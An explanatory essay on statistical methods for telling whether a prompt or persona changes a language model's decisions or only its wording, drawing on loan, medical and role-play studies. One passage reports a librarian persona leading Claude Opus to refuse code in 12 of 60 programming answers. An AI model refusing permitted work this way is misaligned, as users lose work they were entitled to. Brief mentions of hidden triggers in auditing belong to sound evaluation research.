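# How to tell whether a prompt changes a language model's decisions or only its wording

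## What it means for a prompt to change a model's decisions

A large language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The text it receives, called a prompt, shapes its answer. A model told to answer like a pirate will sound like one, and anyone can see that the prompt worked. Changes in the model's decisions, such as which loan it approves, which treatment it recommends, or whether it agrees to write code, are much harder to see. A bank that instructs its model to be cautious presumably wants different decisions, and a cautious tone is poor evidence that the decisions have changed.

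### How a model produces an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Because this draw, called sampling, is random, the same prompt can give different answers.

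*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The chatbot had never settled on one object. A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, and a claim about what a model decides has to be a claim about probabilities.

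Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers stored in it, until it predicts a huge body of text well. In fine-tuning, the main part of post-training, they adjust the parameters further so that the model's answers in dialogues come closer to what they want. A prompt changes the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes anew for each text, but leaves its parameters unchanged.

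Product operators usually put instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. These instructions often include a persona, which is a character or type of person for the model to speak as. A "conditioning signal" is anything someone puts in the input to change how the model responds, including system prompts, personas and worked examples.

### Surface change and decision change

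A model is a distribution P(y | x, c), where x is the situation, c is the conditioning signal and y is the text of the answer. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same notation, with a question for x and a system prompt for c. It defines a persona broadly enough that one can alter recommendations, refusals and actions as well as tone. Whether a particular persona changes more than tone has to be tested.

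Testing it requires a function D that takes a text and returns the decision in it. For a loan file, D(y) is "approve" or "refuse". The probability of a decision d is the total probability of all the texts that express it:

P(D = d | x, c) = Σ P(y | x, c), summed over every y with D(y) = d.

The model's decision policy is the set of these probabilities across all situations. Its default is the same set without the signal, P(D | x, c₀), where c₀ is whatever the input contains in the signal's place.

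A surface change alters P(y | x, c) but leaves P(D | x, c) unchanged. A decision change alters both, and it alters P(D | x, c) by more than an irrelevant rewording of the prompt would. Because D is determined by the text, decisions can't shift unless the texts do, but the texts can shift by any amount without changing the decisions. Fluent, in-character prose is therefore weak evidence of a decision change, since both kinds of change produce it.

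Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, apply this to models that play characters from books and scripts. They give every consequential action one of five labels for how hard the character pushes: yield, hold, press, oppose or cross (as in crossing a line). Two actions with the same label count as the same, whatever their wording. In their study, D is a language model that reads the action and assigns the label (an LLM judge), so any mistakes it makes become mistakes in the measured decisions.

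### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a bank has a model read loan files and end each answer with "approve" or "refuse", then adds a system prompt telling the model to be cautious. The bank and all its figures are invented, but researchers use prompts of this kind. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes a "cautious and risk-averse" persona as one that weighs downsides heavily and accepts smaller gains to avoid losses, and places that description in five differently worded templates.

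The bank draws 200 files at random from one pool and runs 100 without the cautious prompt and 100 with it. The second batch of answers is full of phrases like "after careful review of the risks", and a clerk could sort the two piles without trouble. Approvals go from 62 to 60. The standard error of the difference between two such proportions is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points. A gap of 2 points is well inside what a fresh draw of files and answers would produce anyway. The bank has clear evidence that the text changed and none that the decisions did.

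Now suppose approvals fall from 62 to 35. The standard error is still about 7 points, so the 27-point gap is roughly four standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in ten thousand tries, so we can conclude that the prompt (or something that came with it) has changed the decisions.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 files per condition, an observed fall of 2 points is compatible with a true fall of 15, and getting the standard error down to 2 points would take around 1,200 files per condition. Totals can also hide changes in individual decisions. If the cautious prompt turned 15 approvals into refusals and 13 refusals into approvals, the number of approvals would drop by only 2, but 28 applicants would get a different answer. The definition concerns the probabilities for each situation x, so a steady total doesn't rule out a decision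 change. Formal significance tests make this arithmetic more precise, but they can't correct for a bad choice of D.

### The line depends on what counts as the decision

For loans the right D is obvious. Often it isn't, and the verdict on a prompt can depend on it.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 12 programming tasks, five times each, under several biographical personas. One persona was a research librarian whose biography contained nothing about how to handle coding tasks. With this persona, Anthropic's Claude Opus included an in-character disclaimer in 55 of 60 answers ("I'm a research librarian, not a software developer") and supplied no code in 12. The persona therefore changed 12 answers if D records only whether the model wrote code, but nearly all of them if D records the disclaimers. A third candidate for D, the share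 of test cases that the code passed, fell from 0.92 to 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same persona, produced no disclaimers and no refusals in 59 complete answers. Salomon and colleagues counted these behaviours only after noticing them in the answers, so the exact figures are exploratory, but the contrast of 55 disclaimers to zero is large enough to need little statistical correction.

A minimalist-engineer persona in the same study comes closer to a pure surface change. It cut the visible length of Opus's answers by 30%, while the share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.90. However, the study could not establish that correctness was unaffected.

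Hedging is the hardest case to classify. A few extra instances of "perhaps" in an essay are a matter of style, and Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, class hedging as surface form, along with tone and punctuation. They separate it from the substance of an answer, such as recommendations, disagreement and refusals. That seems right for most conversation but wrong for much of medicine. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three models on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, where the main choice is whether to treat or observe. When the prompt described the patient in the third person, no model hedged on any case. When the prompt was written in the voice of a patient anxious about treatment, Claude declined to commit on 13 of the 67. If D can only be "treat" or "observe", it cannot record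 those 13 answers, even though receiving no recommendation is different for the patient from receiving either one.

Treating hedging as its own category creates another difficulty. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* sorted answers into four classes: for a preventive measure, against it, equivocating or sending the reader elsewhere, and lacking evidence. In the first wave, 98% of the answers on which the raters agreed were in the equivocating class. With a D like this, a prompt could change the answers a great deal without moving many of them out of that class.

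Tentative phrasing may also not matter much by itself. In *But it sounded confident*, participants who received medical advice from a chatbot generally rated it as confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative, and disclaimers only modestly affected their willingness to seek a second opinion. It is probably sensible to count a hedge as part of the decision when it changes what the reader is advised to do, and as style when it leaves a clear recommendation in place.

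Completeness raises the same problem in a milder form. Brennan and Cheong asked seventeen characters built on a single model the same questions. All of them answered the checkable factual questions correctly. But when asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the character specified as an advanced physics student volunteered that the answer differs in a computer's floating-point arithmetic. The characters do not differ under a D that marks answers right or wrong, but they do under one that lists the facts each answer supplies. The mathematics doesn't determine which D to use, so the experimenter should choose one to suit the purpose of the test, and do so before reading the answers, because afterwards it is easy to find a D that gives the preferred result.

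### Five questions inside the word "genuine"

People who ask whether a persona's effect is genuine may be asking any of five things.

1. Does the choice change? This is the loan calculation above.
2. Does it change because of what the signal means? Models also react to incidental wording and to the mere presence of extra text. Separating these takes paraphrases of the signal, which should have the same effect, and unrelated prompts of similar length, which should have none. Choosing an unrelated prompt is harder than it sounds: Salomon and colleagues included the librarian as a length-matched control, and it had the largest effect on correctness in the study.
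3. Does the change extend to new situations? A prompt that makes a model stricter about personal loans may do nothing for mortgages or insurance claims.
4. Does it survive challenge? A user may argue with the decision, or ask the model to drop the character. Brennan and Cheong want every such test paired with a calm version of the same scenario, since without one there is no way to measure how far the pressure moved the answer.
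5. Does an internal representation that drives the choice change as well? Two prompts could yield the same refusals, one by altering how the model represents an applicant's risk and the other by adding a late push towards the word "refuse". Only the activations could tell these apart.

The answers need not agree. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, whose 2026 test suite *Personascope* measures both how firmly a model holds a persona and how far its values drift, report a clean example. A short seed prompt put OpenAI's GPT-4o into a persona called Spiral. It scored 0.81 out of 1 for depth of adoption, a measure that includes requests to step out of character, yet the model still refused all 40 harmful requests. The persona held up under challenge and the refusals never moved. (The drift measure mostly records movement towards harm, so a shift in something like loan approvals would have escaped it.)

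Whether a persona survives a challenge also depends on how the question is asked. On one of the suite's step-out-of-character probes, a fine-tuned persona scored 0.80 when the question was leading and 0.00 when it was open. A claim that a persona "survives challenge" therefore means little unless it describes the challenge.

### Whether there is a policy underneath the persona

All five questions compare the model under a signal with the model at its default. In an influential account, Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters in play and narrows them down as the text proceeds. They call a chatbot "role-play all the way down". On this view the model has no true voice of its own, so the default is not its real behavior, and a persona is not a mask over it. But they were describing models before fine-tuning, and they say it is unclear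 how fine-tuning affects this account.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished chatbots. In pre-training a model learns to simulate a great many characters, because predicting human writing requires it. Post-training then refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, and that character is mainly what users meet. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the Assistant a "privileged persona" for this reason. *R²A* (2026) gives the thought a formula, which in the present notation reads

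P(y | x, c) = ∫ q(z | x, c) P(y | x, z) dz.

Here z ranges over personas, q is the weight that the situation and the signal give to each persona, and the last factor is the probability of the text under that persona. Setting c to c₀ changes the weights but does not remove z. If this is right, the model has no persona-free state, and deleting a persona from the prompt returns it to the Assistant persona.

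Marks and colleagues stress that how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains is an open question. The possible answers range from the Assistant being the only source of goals to the model having goals of its own and merely acting the part. One of their experiments shows why the question is hard to answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a human's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability exercise (heads) and a plan to poison a water supply (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its pre-trained counterpart usually gave the two about even odds. Post-training had evidently shaped words that did not belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this settle the question.

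*Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) explains why behaviour may never easily show whether a model has a character's beliefs and desires or is only playing the character. A model that plays the character well will act like one that truly has those beliefs and desires in a very wide range of situations. Internal evidence is similarly ambiguous, since a representation of a belief might belong to the model or to the character it is playing.

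In tests of prompts, "underlying policy" may mean only the default, P(D | x, c₀). This can be measured without assuming that the model has a truer self, but it depends on the choice of c₀. Salomon and colleagues use a neutral system prompt, while Zhang and colleagues remove the character's personality and goals but keep its name, location and factual memories so that the story still makes sense. The bank would do best to keep its ordinary system prompt and delete only the instruction to be cautious.

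## Statistical tests on samples of a model's answers

The common check of asking a question once with a prompt and once without it can't show whether the prompt changed the decision, because each answer is a single random draw. Suppose the invented bank's model approves a borderline loan file 62% of the time, and the cautious prompt has no effect on it. Two answers, one from each condition, will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47%. If the prompt instead cuts approvals to 35%, the two answers will disagree 54% of the time. Disagreement is therefore only slightly more likely after a large change than after no change. The bank needs many answers from each condition and a rule for comparing them.

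### Comparing two batches of text

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes distribution-based perturbation analysis, a general four-step procedure that requires only sampling answers from the model.

1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a vector that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Score the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let P₀ be the similarities of all pairs within the first batch, and P₁ the similarities of all pairs that take one answer from each batch. With k = 20, that makes 190 similarities within and 400 across.
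3. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence: ½ KL(P₀‖M) + ½ KL(P₁‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.
4. Pool all 2k answers, deal them at random into two new batches of k, and recompute the divergence. Do this B times and count the reshuffles whose divergence is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

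The last step works because, if the prompt has no effect, all 2k answers come from the same distribution and the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary. The real split should then give a divergence similar to those from random splits. If 4 of 999 reshuffles match or exceed the observed divergence, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The added 1s count the real split among the possible ones, so p can never be zero. The shuffle has to move whole answers because each answer enters many pairs, so the similarities are not independent.

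A small p-value justifies the claim that the two prompts give different distributions of answers, in some respect that the embedding captures. A large p-value means only that the test found no shift with this question, this embedding and this k. When Rauba and colleagues varied the length of the prompt, five of eight personas produced a significant shift at 200 tokens and none did at 800 or 900. The personas may have mattered less in long prompts, or the test may have lost the power to detect their effect, and the p-values can't show which.

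In their main experiment, they asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles not to shift the answers and other roles to shift them. GPT-4's results roughly fit this. None of the four medical roles produced a significant shift, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for a machine-learning conference) did, though "child" and "robot from the future" did not. The medical roles still had divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, so a value of 0.2 alone does not indicate an effect in this design. Several smaller models did not show this pattern. For Gemma-2-9B, for example, "doctor" produced a significant shift and "child" did not.

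Anyone who tests eight personas at the 5% level has about a one in three chance of at least one false positive, even if none of the personas has an effect. The simplest correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest as a default, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests.

### Why a pirate accent can trigger rejection

This procedure compares the text of the answers, but the bank needs to know whether the decisions changed. Embeddings capture vocabulary and tone as well as meaning. If a persona approves exactly the same loans in pirate dialect, its answers may well be closer to each other than to the originals, and the test will then correctly detect a difference between the distributions.

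The result also depends on the embedding model. Three of the eight personas were significant with the model that Rauba and colleagues used for most of their experiments, but all eight, including "doctor", were significant with each of three alternatives. The measure of distance between P₀ and P₁ mattered too, as "doctor" was significant under only three of six measures. The ranking of personas was more stable, with "child" showing the largest shift under all four embeddings. The method therefore seems reasonable for ranking prompts by how much they change the text. It is much less useful for a yes-or-no answer on whether acting as a doctor changes the medical advice, because a change in tone could explain the significant results just as well.

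A statistical test can detect a difference between two samples of text using features that ignore meaning. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by five OpenAI models. It applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, to simple features of the texts. With 8,800 texts in each sample, word count, emotional tone and the share of words longer than six letters each separated the models well. Such a test would presumably also detect a persona that only makes answers longer.

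### Testing the decision instead

To fix this, the bank first applies D, which reduces each answer to "approve" or "refuse". It then runs the same permutation test on the labels, using the difference between the two approval rates as its statistic. A pirate and a banker who each approve 62% of files now look identical, as the bank wants.

The difficulty now lies in D. If the model has to end each answer with one of two words, a few lines of code can extract the decision, but some answers will contain neither word. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, ask simulated shoppers yes-or-no questions and keep only the answers that begin with "Yes" or "No". Discarding the other answers is harmless when they are rare and equally common in both conditions. But a cautious prompt might well make a model decline to decide more often, so it's safer to give those answers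 their own category, as with the hedged answers about aneurysms.

Free-form answers usually need an LLM judge, and judges make mistakes. Let θ be the true approval rate, q₁ the probability that the judge recognises an approval as one, and q₀ the probability that it recognises a refusal. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the approval rate that the judge will report as

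p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, its errors make real differences look smaller. With q₀ = q₁ = 0.9, a true fall from 62% to 35% appears as a fall from 59.6% to 38%, so a 27-point difference is measured as about 22 points.

Errors that differ between conditions are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the true approval rate is 60% with and without a pirate persona. On plain answers, the judge labels 98% of both approvals and refusals correctly, so the measured approval rate is 59.6%. Pirate dialect lowers its accuracy on approvals to 80%, so the measured rate is 48.8%. The bank sees a fall of about 11 points caused entirely by the judge's errors on the change of voice, which the bank was trying to filter out.

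Solving the equation for θ gives the correction (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with q₀ and q₁ estimated from answers whose correct labels are known. In the pirate example, it recovers 60%. However, the bank would need to label answers from both conditions by hand and estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each condition. A single pooled correction would slightly widen the false gap instead of removing it.

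### Rewording as the null hypothesis

Even with a perfect D, a test will detect a difference between almost any two prompts if the sample is large enough. To demonstrate this in *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. They drew 168,700 answers to each of two versions of the question, and a trivial edit moved the share of "yes" from 0.870 to 0.948.

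The paper is inconsistent about what the edit was. Its introduction describes only two added full stops, which turn "RA Fisher" into "R.A. Fisher". The caption of the figure that reports the two numbers also changes "Was he great?" to "Was he a great man?", which arguably alters the question slightly. A later experiment uses "a great man" in every version. The two numbers therefore probably reflect both edits rather than the full stops alone.

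Few people would call this a change of mind about Fisher in either form. Yet with 168,700 answers per version, the 8-point gap is about 80 standard errors wide. With 100, it would be just under two. The standard test's null hypothesis, that the two probabilities are exactly equal, is nearly always false, so whether the test rejects it depends mostly on how many answers the experimenter collects.

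Acharyya and colleagues replace it with a null hypothesis that people care about. The user lists rewordings that ought to make no difference. Each rewording j has its own probability of "yes", p_j, and the null hypothesis says that the probability under the new prompt, p′, lies within the range these cover. The test statistic is the smallest distance to any rewording,

T = min over j of |p̂_j − p̂′|,

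where the hats mark estimates from samples. The test rejects when T exceeds a threshold ε.

Suppose a model gives one borderline loan file approval probabilities of 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70 under eight wordings of the bank's ordinary system prompt. The original wording gives 0.62, and a prompt with a cautious persona gives 0.66. With 5,000 answers per condition, the gap between 0.66 and 0.62 is about four standard errors, so a standard test rejects. But the nearest rewording is only 0.01 away from the persona's result, so the paraphrase test with ε = 0.05 does not reject. The persona's effect is no larger than rewording alone can produce. If the persona gives 0.35 instead, the nearest rewording is 0.20 away, well above ε, and the paraphrase test rejects.

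The choice of ε and of the number of rewordings, m, trades validity against power. Validity means that the test seldom rejects when the null hypothesis is true; power is how often it rejects when the null is false. Assume that the rewordings' probabilities scatter evenly between a and b. Wherever p′ lies in that range, each rewording lands within ε of it with probability at least ε/(b − a), so the chance that all m of them miss is at most (1 − ε/(b − a))^m. Keeping this below a false-alarm rate α requires

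m ≥ |log α| / |log(1 − ε/(b − a))|.

For a range of 0.55 to 0.70, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the test needs eight rewordings. With these settings, it often misses personas just outside the range. For example, it would detect a persona that gives 0.52 only about 32% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.02 lets the test detect that persona every time, if the probabilities are known exactly, but requires 21 rewordings.

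In practice the probabilities are estimates, and with more rewordings, one bad estimate is more likely to land near p̂′ by chance and mask a real difference. In theory, the number of answers per rewording should therefore grow faster than the square of m. In one run of the Fisher experiment, the procedure set 26 rewordings, 192,307 answers to each and a threshold of 0.085. The whole experiment took about 20 million answers, 100 hours on one graphics processor and roughly $200. The test largely stopped rejecting the edit from "RA" to "R.A." It still had power to detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", but less power for the milder change to "geneticist".

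I trust the idea more than the exact guarantees. They assume an even scatter, which the measured probabilities in the Fisher experiment did not follow. Choosing which rewordings to include also takes judgement. Acharyya and colleagues count "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician", and a stricter user would get a narrower range. If a model's answers vary greatly with phrasing, the range will be so wide that almost any persona will pass as harmless. That result is correct as a comparison with rewording, but the bank should probably worry about a model this sensitive to phrasing.

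The method also handles only yes-or-no answers so far. When Acharyya and colleagues asked for open-ended descriptions of why Fisher was great and compared the embeddings with a standard test, the full stops alone made the test reject the null hypothesis far too often. This is another reason to extract the decision first.

### Testing across many situations

With thousands of files, the bank could make a different mistake and find a difference where none exists. Helm and Priebe ran a mock survey in which simulated shoppers of various ages, jobs and incomes said whether they would buy a product. To create a case with no true difference, they split 50 phrasings of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested whether shoppers preferred one half. In some configurations, two standard paired tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, found a difference more than 80% of the time,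 at a significance level that should have limited such false positives to 5%.

Both tests assume that the simulated shoppers are independent, but the same model plays them all, so a phrasing that deters one tends to deter the others. Adding shoppers makes the result look more certain without adding information about phrasing.

Their solution is to treat the phrasing as the unit of analysis. For the bank, this means writing M versions of its ordinary system prompt and running the same files through each version twice, with and without the cautious instruction. For each version, the bank records the difference in approval rates across all files. If the instruction does nothing, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the bank can build its null distribution by flipping signs at random. If there are eight versions and the approval rate falls in all of them, only 2 of the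 256 possible sign patterns are as extreme, so p = 2/256, or about 0.008. With five versions, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so even a large effect could not reach the 5% level.

Money is therefore better spent on more phrasings than on more repeats. Helm and Priebe found that 20 phrasings with 5 repeats each gave much more statistical power than 5 phrasings with 20 repeats each, for nearly every model they tried. The bank also needs to test several wordings of the cautious instruction, because with only one it can't tell whether an effect comes from caution in general or from that particular sentence.

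Counting individual changes needs a baseline too. In the earlier example, 28 applicants got a different answer under the cautious prompt, although the total barely moved. To interpret that number, we need to know how many answers would change if the bank merely reworded its prompt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for medical questions in *Compared to What?*. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not evidence of gender bias on its own.

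One proposal is to include a paraphrase as a kind of placebo in every experiment that tests a prompt edit, matched to the real edit in the share of tokens it changes. A reanalysis applied this control to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and about six would be expected by chance at the 5% level if there were no real effects. The same method did find a clear gender bias in a task where the model guesses people's occupations from short biographies, so the control doesn't erase every effect.

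Counting flips is also crude. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the most likely answer, and a flip count may miss the change. Yang and colleagues detected effects far more often when they compared the answer probabilities for each question, again by Jensen-Shannon divergence, than when they counted flips. Divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so they add a regression when they predict which way the answers should move. For the bank, the prediction is that caution should lower approvals.

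Personas can still have larger effects than rewording. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording the prompt for simulated study participants moved their scores by up to 13.3 percentage points, but changing how the prompt specified the participant moved them by more in all four cases tested.

### Allowing for a tolerance

Another way to ignore trivial differences is to decide in advance how large a difference matters. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an early test of this kind for companies and regulators who want to know whether an updated model still behaves like the one they approved. The null hypothesis is that the two models' distributions of a behaviour score, such as toxicity, differ by no more than the threshold ε.

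The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, both models answer, a scoring function gives the scores b and b′, and a small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how they will differ. The wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The test rejects if the wealth ever reaches 20. While the true difference stays within the tolerance, the wealth can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor can therefore check after every answer and stop as soon as there is enough evidence. Doing this with an ordinary test would raise its false-alarm rate.

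Richter and colleagues set ε by measuring a difference they were willing to accept. In one case, this was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. In another, on translation, it was the distance between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples, and the test then distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger translation model in nearly every run after about 100 samples. They compared models, but the same test can compare one model with and without a system prompt. The method needs a scoring function for the behaviour being tested, and it is not designed to find rare changes, such as a hidden trigger that affects one prompt in a million.

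The bank also needs a tolerance to claim that a prompt changed only the wording. It has to show that any difference in approval rates is within that tolerance. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a test on a tiny sample can miss even a large difference. Suppose the bank decides that 5 points either way are unimportant, runs 3,000 files in each condition, and sees approvals go from 62% to 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 0.5, which is within the tolerance. The earlier 100 files per condition are far too few for this. Even with 3,000, some decisions could flip to approval and others to denial, and these changes could cancel out in the total.

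### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

All of these tests need someone to choose D, so they can miss a change the experimenter never considered. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that automates the search. It groups prompts by topic and collects answers from the original model and the altered one. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 answers from each of the two models and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model then scores how well each answer in a held-out set fits each side of the hypothesis. It sees one answer at a time and isn't told which model wrote it. The hypothesis counts as validated if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

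The pipeline finds a difference in one set of answers and tests it on another, which avoids choosing D to fit answers already read.

To test whether the pipeline finds real changes, Pope and colleagues used system instructions to give Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 36 different personas, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone who wants to influence the world. They looked only at prompts about other topics. The validated hypotheses separated the two versions with an average AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that a random answer from one side scores higher than a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In every run at least one hypothesis described the persona correctly, and on average 65% of the topics yielded such a hypothesis. The rate ranged from 88% for the wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, a stance the model seldom expressed even when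 told to.

The pipeline also detected side effects that a narrower D had missed. After ten small edits to the facts stored in a Llama model, a test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change, but the pipeline showed that the edited model's answers kept drifting towards Albania, Belarus and the USSR. One of the edits had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to an unrelated question.

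However, an AUC of 0.94 is weaker evidence of a change in decisions than it looks, because the second model can use any cue that the hypothesis mentions. Pope and colleagues say that hypotheses tend to bundle tone, style, stance and content, because bundles separate the models better. For example, one validated hypothesis is that the Hindu persona answers in terms of dharma while the default answers as a neutral AI, but the advice they give may or may not differ. The number of validated hypotheses also depends on which model scores them. For the edited Llama, it averaged 29 with one scorer and 14 with another. The pipeline is probably best used to suggest candidates for D, which the bank can then test on fresh answers with the methods above.

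### Why the distribution moved, and whether it will move elsewhere

Even a well-run two-sample test can't show why a prompt changed a model's decisions. Suppose the bank extracts decisions cleanly, uses many wordings of both prompts, and finds that approvals fall by 27 points, far more than any rewording causes. The cautious prompt may have changed how the model weighs the risk of default, or any text containing the word "risk" might have had the same effect. Yang and colleagues explain that this problem is inherent because a variable like gender or caution can reach the model only through particular words, so every edit changes both the variable and its wording. Log-odds contrasts between prompts that differ in one attribute can narrow down the possible explanations.

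The result also may not hold for other topics, such as mortgages, or for next year's model. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 topics about personality and values, the pipeline validated no differences. On 50 groups of sentence-completion prompts about people, professions and religions, it validated about ten, mostly vaguer or less accurate completions. An auditor with only the first set of prompts would have reported no side effects. Changing the model can matter even more. In the sneaker survey, Helm and Priebe found that the size and direction of the shoppers' preference varied between models, including models from the same family.

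## Comparing each choice with what the model would do without the prompt

Batches of answers can show that a prompt shifts decisions overall, but not how it affected any particular decision. To test a single decision, an experimenter can delete only the persona, keep the rest of the situation word for word, and run the model again. If the choice stays the same, the model may not have needed the persona to make it, even if the choice fits the persona.

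Ordinary compliance checks don show how much an instruction changes a model's decisions. Suppose a bank tells its model to refuse applicants who have no income, and the model refuses 98% of them. If the model already refused 97% of them without the instruction, the instruction has added only one refusal per hundred of these applicants, even though the 98% rate makes it look highly effective.

### How ANIMASK separates the persona from the default

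Zhang and colleagues made this comparison thousands of times. They took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts, stopped each one between 50% and 70% of the way through, and had language models play the characters from there. A card describes each character's personality, relationships, private knowledge and goals. Six models took turns playing the main characters: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. The resulting stories contained 3,846 decision points, moments when a character makes a choice with consequences.

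For each decision point, an LLM judge gives three ratings on the five-label scale (yield, hold, press, oppose, cross).

- The implied set is the label that the card calls for, plus one neighbouring label if the card clearly supports it. The judge sees the card and the situation, but not what the character did.
- The actual label describes what the character did.
- The no-persona label describes what the model does at the same moment when the sentence "You are a character in this story" replaces the card. The basic facts about the character and the story so far stay the same.

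The judge labels the two actions without knowing which one came from the model with the card. Each decision point then falls into one of four cells. The percentages here are for GPT-5.5.

| | Actual label inside the implied set | Actual label outside the implied set |
|---|---|---|
| **No-persona label is the same** | Obeyed but unnecessary: 69% | Default overrides the persona: 6% |
| **No-persona label is different** | Obeyed and effective: 17% | Neither: 8% |

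Adherence is the total of the left column, 86%. Efficacy is the lower left cell alone, 17%.

In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job at Lady Isolde's manor and want to be paid and leave. Isolde orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's card puts solidarity with a companion in danger above his own comfort, so the judge's implied set contains only "oppose". With the card, GPT-5.5 has Caspar refuse to leave Nell, which the judge labels "oppose". Without it, Caspar walks towards the room as ordered while looking for exits, which counts as "press" because he still pursues his goal by ordinary means, so the decision falls in the "obeyed and effective" cell.

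At one point in a replay with Claude, Isolde's choice follows the model's default rather than her card. Her card places her supremacy above any moral restraint and calls for a forceful action here, but she makes a more cautious choice, as the model does without the card.

### Obeyed but unnecessary

The main results cover the 2,824 decision points of characters who still answered interview questions in line with their cards. The last column shows how often the character followed the persona when the choice the model would make without the prompt was not one the persona implied.

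| Model | Adherence | Default already in the implied set | Efficacy | Followed the persona when the default was outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 74% | 0.17 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 73% | 0.16 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 81% | 0.07 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 74% | 0.18 | 68% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 72% | 0.16 | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 74% | 0.16 | 60% |

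At about three decision points in four, the model would have acted within the persona's range without the card, so the adherence column alone makes the cards seem to control the characters better than they do. This is partly because the cards seldom require anything unusual. At 53% of the points the judge's call was "press", which only means pursuing a goal in ordinary ways, and the models did this 80% of the time without a card and 86% with one. The cards made more difference when they required open opposition (70% without, 85% with) or crossing a line (66% without, 80% with).

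Low efficacy therefore has two causes. The persona often had nothing to change, and when it did, it made the change only about 60% of the time with most models. The stronger the action a card called for, the more often the character did something milder: 3% of the time for "press", 8% for "oppose" and 20% for "cross". A character's trait score from the interview did not predict how much its card changed its choices. The rank correlation between that score and efficacy ranged from −0.22 to +0.09 across the six models.

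### Could random draws produce these numbers?

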